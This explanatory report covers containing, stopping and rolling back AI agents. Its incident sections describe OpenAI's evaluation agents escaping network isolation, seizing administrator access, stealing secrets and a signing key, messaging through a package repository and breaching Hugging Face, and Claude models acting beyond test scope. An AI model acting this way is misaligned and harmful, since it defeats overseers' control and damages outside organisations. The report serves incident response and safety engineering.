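Blocking the schedule was the best response to an early alert. By the time of a late alert, the error was already in the assistant's memory, so blocking the schedule did not reduce the number of harmful commands the assistant sent. Blocking all devices prevented the harm but also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong.

When the alert came late, Airlock did no better than stopping the planner's whole team. Both prevented every harmful lamp command and kept all ten automation commands, and neither produced a correct answer. Airlock left the assistant running, but about 33 of its answers per run relied on the faulty schedule. Those answers count as healthy work only if a wrong answer is better than none, and users would often prefer none.

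The selective cut was more useful in a second test, in which agents used a shared calendar to prepare meeting rooms with real lamps. Zhan and colleagues corrupted one booking and ran the test with several language models. Without containment, the agents sent wrong lamp commands or posted wrong announcements in every group of runs. With either form of Airlock, they did neither after the alert. When the planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering at all, while the selective cut let it correctly answer five of six questions, all but the one about the affected room.

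Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the built-in stop controls of A2A and LangGraph, using simpler scripted agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent in A2A prevented further harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling all the agents prevented them in all 42 but lost all the healthy work that was at risk. Airlock also prevented them in all 42, and in the typical run it saved 83% of that work with full quarantine and all of it with the selective cut. In a run-by-run comparison, however, the two forms differed by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The selective cut had a clear advantage only when faulty agents kept starting new tasks, in which case it saved all the healthy work, compared with 54% for full quarantine.

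### Delays and missing records

A stop command has to arrive before the action it is meant to prevent. When planning a selective cut, Airlock counts a command as useful only if

now + *β* + *L* < *d*,

where *β* is a 50-millisecond allowance for planning, *L* is the expected delay in reaching the machine (normally 400 milliseconds) and *d* is the earliest time the harmful action could happen. A command is therefore useful only against actions more than 0.45 seconds away.

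Actual delays can be longer. On the busiest machine, the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or more. In the smart home, this left enough time because the first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the late alert. An agent that could pay a refund within a second of reading a bad figure would leave too little time.

Airlock deals with uncertain delays by initially stopping more than it needs to. It places temporary holds around the affected work, waits until every machine has confirmed them and sent its records, then releases what it can. In the main tests, this typically took 0.18 seconds. When Zhan and colleagues added a 4-second delay to the commands, it took about 6 seconds, and no harmful action got through. A version that ignored the timing rule let one through in 12 runs.

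With 63 agents, the central program could not keep up with the records, which arrived with typical delays of up to a minute and a half. Only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alert. Airlock still reported the situation as unresolved and released nothing too early, much as Zhu and Wang's protocol reports "unknown". Zhan and colleagues estimate that their prototype's practical limit is roughly ten agents on three machines.

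In most of the tests, the alert identified the exact output that had gone wrong. In 36 further runs, it identified only a later symptom, and Airlock always ranked that symptom as the most likely cause and the true source second. Containing only the symptom prevented further harm in 27 of these runs but failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the true source had also fed other agents.

Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may make mistakes or obey planted instructions, but don't try to evade Airlock by looking for ways to communicate that it doesn't record. Their motivating example is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents turned a shared package repository into a message board. Airlock could have traced those messages only if every use of the repository had gone through its own programs.

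The choice between partial and total shutdown therefore depends on how much the operator trusts the records. If one of the wholesaler's agents has misread a delivery note, and the records show which agents used its figures, the operator has little reason to stop the others. If agents may be passing messages through an unrecorded channel, the operator cannot tell which of them are unaffected, so it is safer to stop them all and restart each one only after checking what it has read.

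## Emergency shutdown in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let a security test continue after an alert. It then shut down a service that the tested agents had taken over, and restarted its tests two days later. Over the following week, agents being tested got past their network isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

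The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, as did two research firms, but OpenAI left some points undisclosed.

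| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access that OpenAI did not intend them to have |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face contains the intrusion into its systems |
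| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke exposed credentials and learns that it has already replaced two of them |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The containment date is approximate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". OpenAI's record of the agents' actions at Hugging Face ends on Monday 13 July.

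### One credential for many runs

OpenAI's research agents often need to install software. To keep them from contacting public sites directly, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them on request. Many separate training and evaluation runs used the same Artifactory credential by design.

The runs shared a credential, which made new runs easy to set up. But OpenAI could not revoke it for one run without cutting off the others, and investigators could not use it to tell which run had made a request. A separate, attenuated credential for each run would have avoided both problems.

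The shared credential also gave agents more access than they needed. OpenAI provided it for fetching packages, but agents could use it for other purposes without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn their ordinary access into administrator access. Narrower permissions might not have prevented this, because a credential's scope limits an agent only if the service enforces it correctly.

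### Who could order a stop, and on what evidence

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised the alert. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were misusing Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's report doesn't explain their reasoning or identify anyone who could have overruled them.

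An evaluation that asks agents to attack computer systems will probably set off security alerts even when it runs as planned, so the staff may have taken the link to ExploitGym as a harmless explanation. But the scanning targeted OpenAI's own network, and agents had held administrator access to Artifactory since the previous evening.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

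Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. By 5 July, responders had much stronger evidence of a compromise, including an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline that day, more than a week after the agents had gained administrator access.

The response to the second emergency was faster, but still too slow. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of Artifactory's permissions. At 14:43, agents began reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Responders started stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent solved its assigned task.

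OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is false. They can also end the experiment themselves. In June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, a pause would have been due more than two hours before the agents reached the stored secrets.

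The rule depends on someone answering the alert, so OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody does. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, because staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

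### What revocation covered

On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' Artifactory credentials. By the next day, it had removed the shared credential from new runs and deployed a rebuilt copy of Artifactory. These steps dealt with the credentials OpenAI had issued, but agents soon found others.

On 9 July, the rebuilt service issued agents one-year access tokens without requiring a login. The agents tried and failed to use these to gain administrator access. Still, one-year tokens are a poor choice for an evaluation, and they undid some of the benefit of removing the shared credential.

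A worse problem began on 13 July, when agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Until OpenAI replaced the key, revoking existing tokens would have achieved little, because the agents could make new ones. Six days later, agents in a different run, using a different model, recovered key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator token.

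The agents had also created accounts and programs that did not depend on their original credentials. Revoking those credentials could leave the accounts and programs active, so responders had to find each one separately. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers, the isolated environments in which programs run.

OpenAI could not revoke the Hugging Face credentials that its agents had found exposed on the internet or taken from Hugging Face's systems. Only their owners or Hugging Face could do that, and OpenAI did not ask until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory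 service in its own investigation.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion affected its data there. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. The stolen credentials could have kept working for another week if Hugging Face had waited to learn who was responsible before revoking them.

Hugging Face still had to work out which credentials to revoke. Its log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, so its staff used language models to reconstruct what had happened and list the credentials the intruder had touched. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They recommend that other companies have such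 a model tested and ready before an emergency. Running the model on a company's own machines also keeps the stolen credentials in the log from going to an outside provider.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials before it knew the extent of the damage. On 16 July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, recounts that Hugging Face added findings about customer content on 27 July and corrected other parts of its account later. Waiting for those findings would have left the credentials valid in the meantime, and replacing a credential unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

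| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked or replaced | The agents' credentials, the shared credential in new runs, and the administrator accounts that agents had created | The affected credentials and tokens, followed by a wider precautionary replacement |
| Rebuilt | Artifactory in early July; later the compromised computing cluster, its database and its storage | The compromised machines |
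| Closed off | ExploitGym, and research runs' access to Artifactory | The flaws that had let the intruder run code |
| Changed | Stronger isolation for risky runs, wider monitoring, and the 30-minute rule | Stricter controls on what may run in its clusters, and alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day |

Hugging Face's change to its alerts is a sensible response to an intrusion that spread through its systems over a weekend. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens because it could not safely assume that none had been affected.

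### Finding everything that had to stop

Responders expanded the shutdown over ten days. They first stopped individual ExploitGym runs, then blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere. They also cut research runs off from Artifactory and, at first, from all outside networks.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every run using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. On 25 July, the company also stopped training and using the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found that another, little-used version from the same family was still running.

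A company can't be sure it has stopped a model unless it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by the type of run, agent or task. These tools would have been useful on 19 July, but they will miss any copy that nobody has registered.

### What had to be true before a restart

Before resuming its evaluations on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access and restricted the requests they could send to Artifactory. The rebuilt service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They then exploited a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer had known about.

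OpenAI could not have blocked a flaw it didn't know about, but it put a version of the shared service back into the same kind of evaluation within two days, knowing that agents had taken that service over. It would have been better to restart only with a second barrier that did not depend on Artifactory. OpenAI now puts risky runs behind two separate layers of network controls.

The repairs also did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model OpenAI tested had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main research model while agents had unintended internet access, and a new credential could not remove what the model had learned during that period.

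OpenAI's later restart rules are stricter. OpenAI did not automatically restore even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations, and each use of the affected models needs its own review of the network, prompt and monitoring. The report does not specify the criteria for passing this review, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the new rules make it to repeat the decision of 7 July.

Anthropic set more concrete conditions after its own incidents that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting, it built a program that detects escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.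 This can help even when the agent has found an unknown flaw, but only if the program detects what the agent is doing.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model try to escape before the real test begins, with no internet access and under close supervision, and to confirm that every task can be solved. Both checks address weaknesses in OpenAI's July restart. Anthropic's own restart was not entirely cautious. When it announced that internal evaluations were running again, it was still fixing errors in its test environments that models had made use of. None of those errors had led to a breach of outside systems, and Anthropic kept some of its riskier training environments paused until people could review them.

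### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October, Anthropic took the broader step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

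Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and found minimal real-world impact. Yet the new restriction applied to all internal evaluations, while the summer pause had covered cybersecurity tests and riskier training. Suspending internet access is less disruptive than stopping evaluations, because tests that don't need live websites can continue.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations may require internet access. For these tests, researchers can replace a website with a saved copy or a simulation, but it may not respond as the real site would. They will then learn less about how Claude behaves on live sites, including whether it has stopped working around restrictions.

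The suspension should prevent internal evaluations from sending forms to real agencies, but it left open what Claude may do during ordinary internal use, where some of the October cases arose. It also works only if the isolation holds. The same decision at OpenAI would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the runs that led to it already had no direct internet access.

It would have mattered more in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and some affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's August guidance to outside evaluators also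 excludes internet access by default, but allows exceptions where a test requires it. In those cases, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

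## Undoing what an agent did, and what happens after a restore

Stopping an agent leaves its finished actions in place, and someone has to decide which to undo. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Kore.ai, which sells agent software, in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. How much a company can reverse depends on the kind of action and on what it saved beforehand.

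### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them. An exact restoration requires three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state in full; the agent, or the person it works for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help; and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

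| Class | What recovery looks like | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state comes back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
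| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Applying these criteria to five common actions gives the following classes.

| Action | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | R1 with a saved copy, otherwise up to R4 | The agent can write the old version back |
| Deleting database records | R1, R3 or R4 | It depends on whether the agent can restore a copy itself, only the hosting company can, or no copy exists |
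| Paying a supplier | R2 if a refund is certain and its cost known, otherwise R3 or R4 | The recipient may refuse to return the money |
| Emailing a customer | R4 | The customer has received it, even if the sender deletes the stored copy |
| Disclosing a password | R4 | A new password stops further use, but nobody can take back what a thief has already read |

The deletion at PocketOS was R3, since only Railway's staff could bring the data back.

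The classes don't measure harm. A corrected invoice sent to a customer is R4 but usually harmless. A huge payment may be R2 and still leave the wholesaler unable to pay wages until the refund arrives. A company that applied the suggested R4 rule strictly would have a clerk approve every email to a customer.

Assigning the classes is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 as R4 and only 31 as R1. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, and the new ratings matched the old ones in only 75 of 148 cases. Most of the changes were to a higher class, and only one of the 31 R1 ratings stayed the same. The ratings differed partly over whether to count people who might notice a change, so the definitions need to be more precise before two companies could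 expect to give a tool the same rating.

Some actions also have no fixed class, because whether they can be undone depends on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a more elaborate editor.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where a rule based on the reversibility classes would have asked for approval. It would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, while a rule that asks before every write would have paused 18. The 11 that the simpler rule would have missed were visits to web pages, which can leak data if the agent puts the data in the address. The class-based rule would not have reduced interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times,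 compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

### Snapshots and the work they can erase

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it undoes the agent's mistake and every other change made since the snapshot. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases.

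They also tried two more careful methods. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did, so it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. The other compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the four cases where both had edited the same line for a person to resolve.

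Database restores carry the same risk. When an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its exact starting state but destroyed the new row. A check that the database matched its earlier state would have passed.

Software can undo an agent's change to a single value on the condition that the agent's value is still in place. To reverse the agent's correction of invoice 1047, it could set the quantity back to twelve only if the quantity is still ten. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of update restored the old value, left later changes to other rows alone, and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

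### Staged changes and compensating actions

A system can also make changes easy to undo by staging them, as Railway's dashboard already did before PocketOS lost its data. Staged changes don't take effect until they are committed, so anyone who spots a mistake before then can discard them.

Once an effect has reached someone else's system, only a compensating action remains. The standard source for this technique is *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem about databases. A database can run a long job as one transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace, but the records involved may then stay locked for hours. A saga splits the job into short transactions T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs

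T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent reserves two chairs, charges the customer and then fails to book a courier. It undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the charge and then releasing the chairs, because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Releasing the chairs first would let another customer buy them before this customer had been refunded.

A saga ends in an acceptable state rather than the original one. Another customer may have found the chairs sold out in the meantime, and the payment company may keep its fee. The refund can also fail, and the system then has to retry it without paying it twice, which is hard when an agent does the retrying.

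### STRATUS: reversing a stack of actions

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects the fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair, and one undoes repairs that make matters worse. The repair agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. Before and after each batch, the system measures how unhealthy the service is:

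μ = w₁*A* + w₂*V* + w₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. If μ has risen, the undo agent reverses the batch.

The undo agent in STRATUS works from a stack, a list from which the last entry added is removed first. If the repair agent deleted a running program and then changed a setting twice, the undo agent reverses the second change, then the first, then restores the program. A language model doesn't choose these steps. STRATUS also refuses commands that have no known undo, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

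Chen and colleagues prove that the service's measured severity never ends up higher than it was when the fault was found. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is hard to achieve in practice. It also does not cover increases in severity within a batch. In one of their examples, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the service's customers would have experienced that increase before the undo agent brought it back to 15.

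The tests used simulated faults and the rather old GPT-4o. On the benchmark AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults, compared with 6 for the best rival agent. On ITBench it repaired 9 of 18, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9%. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because in eight problems STRATUS made the simulated fault disappear by restarting the failing component, which often wouldn't work with a real fault.

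A comparison on the AIOpsLab faults shows the value of the undo agent more clearly, although there were only 13 faults. STRATUS repaired 2 of them with a single attempt. It repaired only 3 with repeated attempts but no undo, because each failed repair left a worse starting point for the next. It repaired 9 with both retries and undo.

All these figures measure task success. The severity rule is a safety property, but Chen and colleagues did not report how often any of the agents left a service in a worse state than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, lists this kind of rollback among several reliability practices for agents and finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

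### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

STRATUS undoes a repair after it has gone wrong. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it finds none.

POLAR relies on entries in which people record which tool can reverse which, how confident they are, and how much a reversal loses, for example through a cancellation fee. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it. An exact inverse scores its confidence weight *w*, a compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), and a step with an irreversible effect scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a weight of 0.95 passes with a loss of 0.1 (a score of 0.855) but fails with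 a loss of 0.2 (0.76). POLAR never carries out the undo, so an error in the entries could let an irreversible action through.

Kang and colleagues tested six mostly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 runs for each model in each setting. They compared POLAR with agents that had no check, agents watched by a second model, and a simplified version of SagaLLM, a system that plans compensating actions in advance.

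Compared with no check, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest got worse. In the shop setting, five of the six got worse, one of them by 0.24. There, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but are also what many customers contact a shop to request.

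The gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility, since a weak model that makes many wrong changes can improve just by making fewer changes. In a further test with one model, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool had one, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full method.

Kang and colleagues say that the score does not measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions, but nobody established how many of them were harmful or unauthorised. The experiment therefore gives no evidence yet that checking whether an action can be undone makes agents safer.

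### AgentRewind: restoring the agent and its files together

An agent's mistake can persist in the files it changed and in the conversation that records its work so far. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

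In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken for testing. It repaired the library correctly, then ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. An agent that started from scratch recovered the files but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 fresh attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs and finished the task.

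The main test had 82 long engineering tasks. After each failed submission, a checking program told the agent the first requirement it had missed.

| After a failed submission | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
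| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Partial restores did badly. With GPT-5.4, restoring the conversation but not the files left the agent with a conversation and files from different moments, and cut completion to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rolled back. Leaving out the note cut completion to 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs, is consistent with the note being important. A language model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan again. No person has checked a sample of these judgements, so the numbers are approximate.

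AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder. It cannot undo network requests or calls to other services. Zhuang and colleagues measured only how much of each task the agents completed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question on the chat system. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for him. Restoring the agent's files or conversation would not have changed the name back.

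### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent while the outside world stays as it is can also cause new harm. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show this with a user who asks an agent to send $500 to someone called Bob:

1. The agent's software saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the request. The bank pays Bob $500.
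3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a garbled reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent now has no record of having paid.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank pays Bob another $500.

Banks and payment companies normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number and return the first result instead of paying again. Here the second request has a new number, so the bank has no reason to connect it with the first, and an auditor would see two ordinary payments.

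Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one, so the restore caused the duplicate payments.

They attribute the double payment to the way language models work. A model can produce slightly different text from the same starting point, even on its most predictable setting, because of rounding in the hardware. Advice to make requests safe to repeat relies on the second request matching the first. The explanation is sound in general, but this example doesn't require it. A random reference number is meant to differ each time, so an ordinary program that generated one after its checkpoint would also pay twice after a restore.

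As a simple precaution, the software can create the reference number before the checkpoint and save it in the checkpoint, or a broker can derive it from something stable, such as the invoice number and the approval. The model should have no part in choosing it. A number calculated from the whole request would be less reliable, because the restored agent might word the payment's description differently, which would change the number.

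### Approvals that work again

A restore can also bring back a used approval. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token meant for a single use and deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it.

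When the server checked only that the token's signature was genuine, both attempts to reuse the token succeeded. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it refused every attempt. Two attempts are very few, but the outcome follows directly from what each server checked. Naming the customer in the token would also have stopped the second deletion, but it would not stop an agent from repeating an approved payment to the same person.

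A restore must not roll back the list of used tokens. Zheng and colleagues cite a user of HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores credentials, who found that a single-use token reappeared after they restored Vault from a snapshot. The restore had returned the server's own records to an earlier state.

### Reports from twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues searched public reports about 12 agent products and found repeated or leftover actions in all of them.

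| Product | Reports | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again on resume |
| OpenClaw | 6 | Repeated processing of incoming messages |
| CrewAI | 5 | The whole group of agents runs twice, and emails go out again |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval |
| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside changes in place |
| Cursor | 4 | Undo also reverts other agents' work |
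| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | Repeated function calls |
| n8n | 3 | Retries cause repeated charges |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent starts its reply early |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents repeat changes to code |
| Vercel AI | 1 | Repeated tool calls |

None of the 12 products surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey shows that duplicate actions are a common problem, but not how often restores cause them, because several of the reports don't involve a restore and the counts depend on how many people use each product and report faults. The link is clear for LangGraph, which also repeated interrupted work on resume in the tests of six frameworks.

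### The proposed remedy

ACRFence is a proposed program that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with that record to determine the response. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result instead of acting again. If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone confirms that the change is intentional. If it relies on an approval that has already been used, ACRFence would send the agent a warning before the request goes out.

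In the $500 example, the second model would have to detect that only the reference number had changed. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that this model could misjudge a request or be tricked. Either mistake costs money. If the user really owed Bob two payments of $500, the program might report the second as done without making it. For payments, a fixed rule that compares the invoice, amount and recipient would be easier to check than a model's judgment. A model makes more sense for tools whose requests nobody has had time to describe.

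### Making a restore safe

Five months after Zheng and colleagues' paper, Wu and colleagues listed the double payment as one of five ways a correct restore can go wrong. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored every run to a randomly chosen checkpoint, and checked for each problem.

| Problem after the restore | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's state | The agent remembers approving a file that has since reverted to an unchecked version | 67% |
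| The checkpoint combined states from different moments | The conversation records passed tests, but the code predates the fix | 28% |
| The outside world has moved on | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests misses a defect it caught the first time | 68% |
| An outside effect is missing from the record | The agent pays again | 2% |

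The larger percentages include many harmless differences because Wu and colleagues counted any change that could alter the task's result as relevant to security. The 2% is low mainly because few of the tasks involved payments, messages or other lasting outside effects, so a company whose agents handle invoices should expect a higher rate. However, the researchers turned 30 of the confirmed problems into attacks, all of which worked.

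What a system saves clearly affects how well a restore works. E2B, which copies an agent's whole virtual machine, had neither of the first two problems. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files and the conversation separately, and in most runs it combined states from different moments. In AgentRewind's tests, agents worked badly in that condition. Even restoring a whole machine doesn't undo changes in outside systems, such as a bank's records.

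Wu and colleagues also got a LangGraph agent to pay an invoice twice on a single approval. The agent paid the invoice and tried to fetch the receipt in the same step, and LangGraph saves its state only when a step ends. When the receipt failed to arrive, LangGraph returned to the state saved after the user's approval but before the payment, so the agent paid again.

Changing whether the state is saved before or after an action does not solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. When the action came first, 90 of the 96 went wrong, typically because the restored agent repeated it. When the save came first, 93 went wrong because the restored agent skipped an action that the saved state wrongly recorded as done. They forced a failure at the worst moment every time, so these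 numbers don't predict how often such errors would occur in normal use.

Both orders fail because the record can show only "paid" or "not paid". Wu and colleagues recommend transactions that cover both systems, requests that are safe to repeat, or a lasting record of outside effects. AID-Guard's request database is such a record, and it can also show that a payment may have gone through.

Frameworks also disagree about what resuming means. *Resume Means Resume* defines the correct behaviour in a mathematical model, which a computer checked exhaustively, and adds six kinds of fault taken from working frameworks. One fault is that a second resume from the same checkpoint returns the outcome of the first, so a clerk who went back and changed her answer from yes to no could still get the result of the yes. Another is that recovery restarts from the first task, which the paper describes as CrewAI's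 normal behaviour. Wu and colleagues, relying on CrewAI's documentation, say that CrewAI does not repeat finished tasks. A company that depends on either behaviour should test the version it uses.

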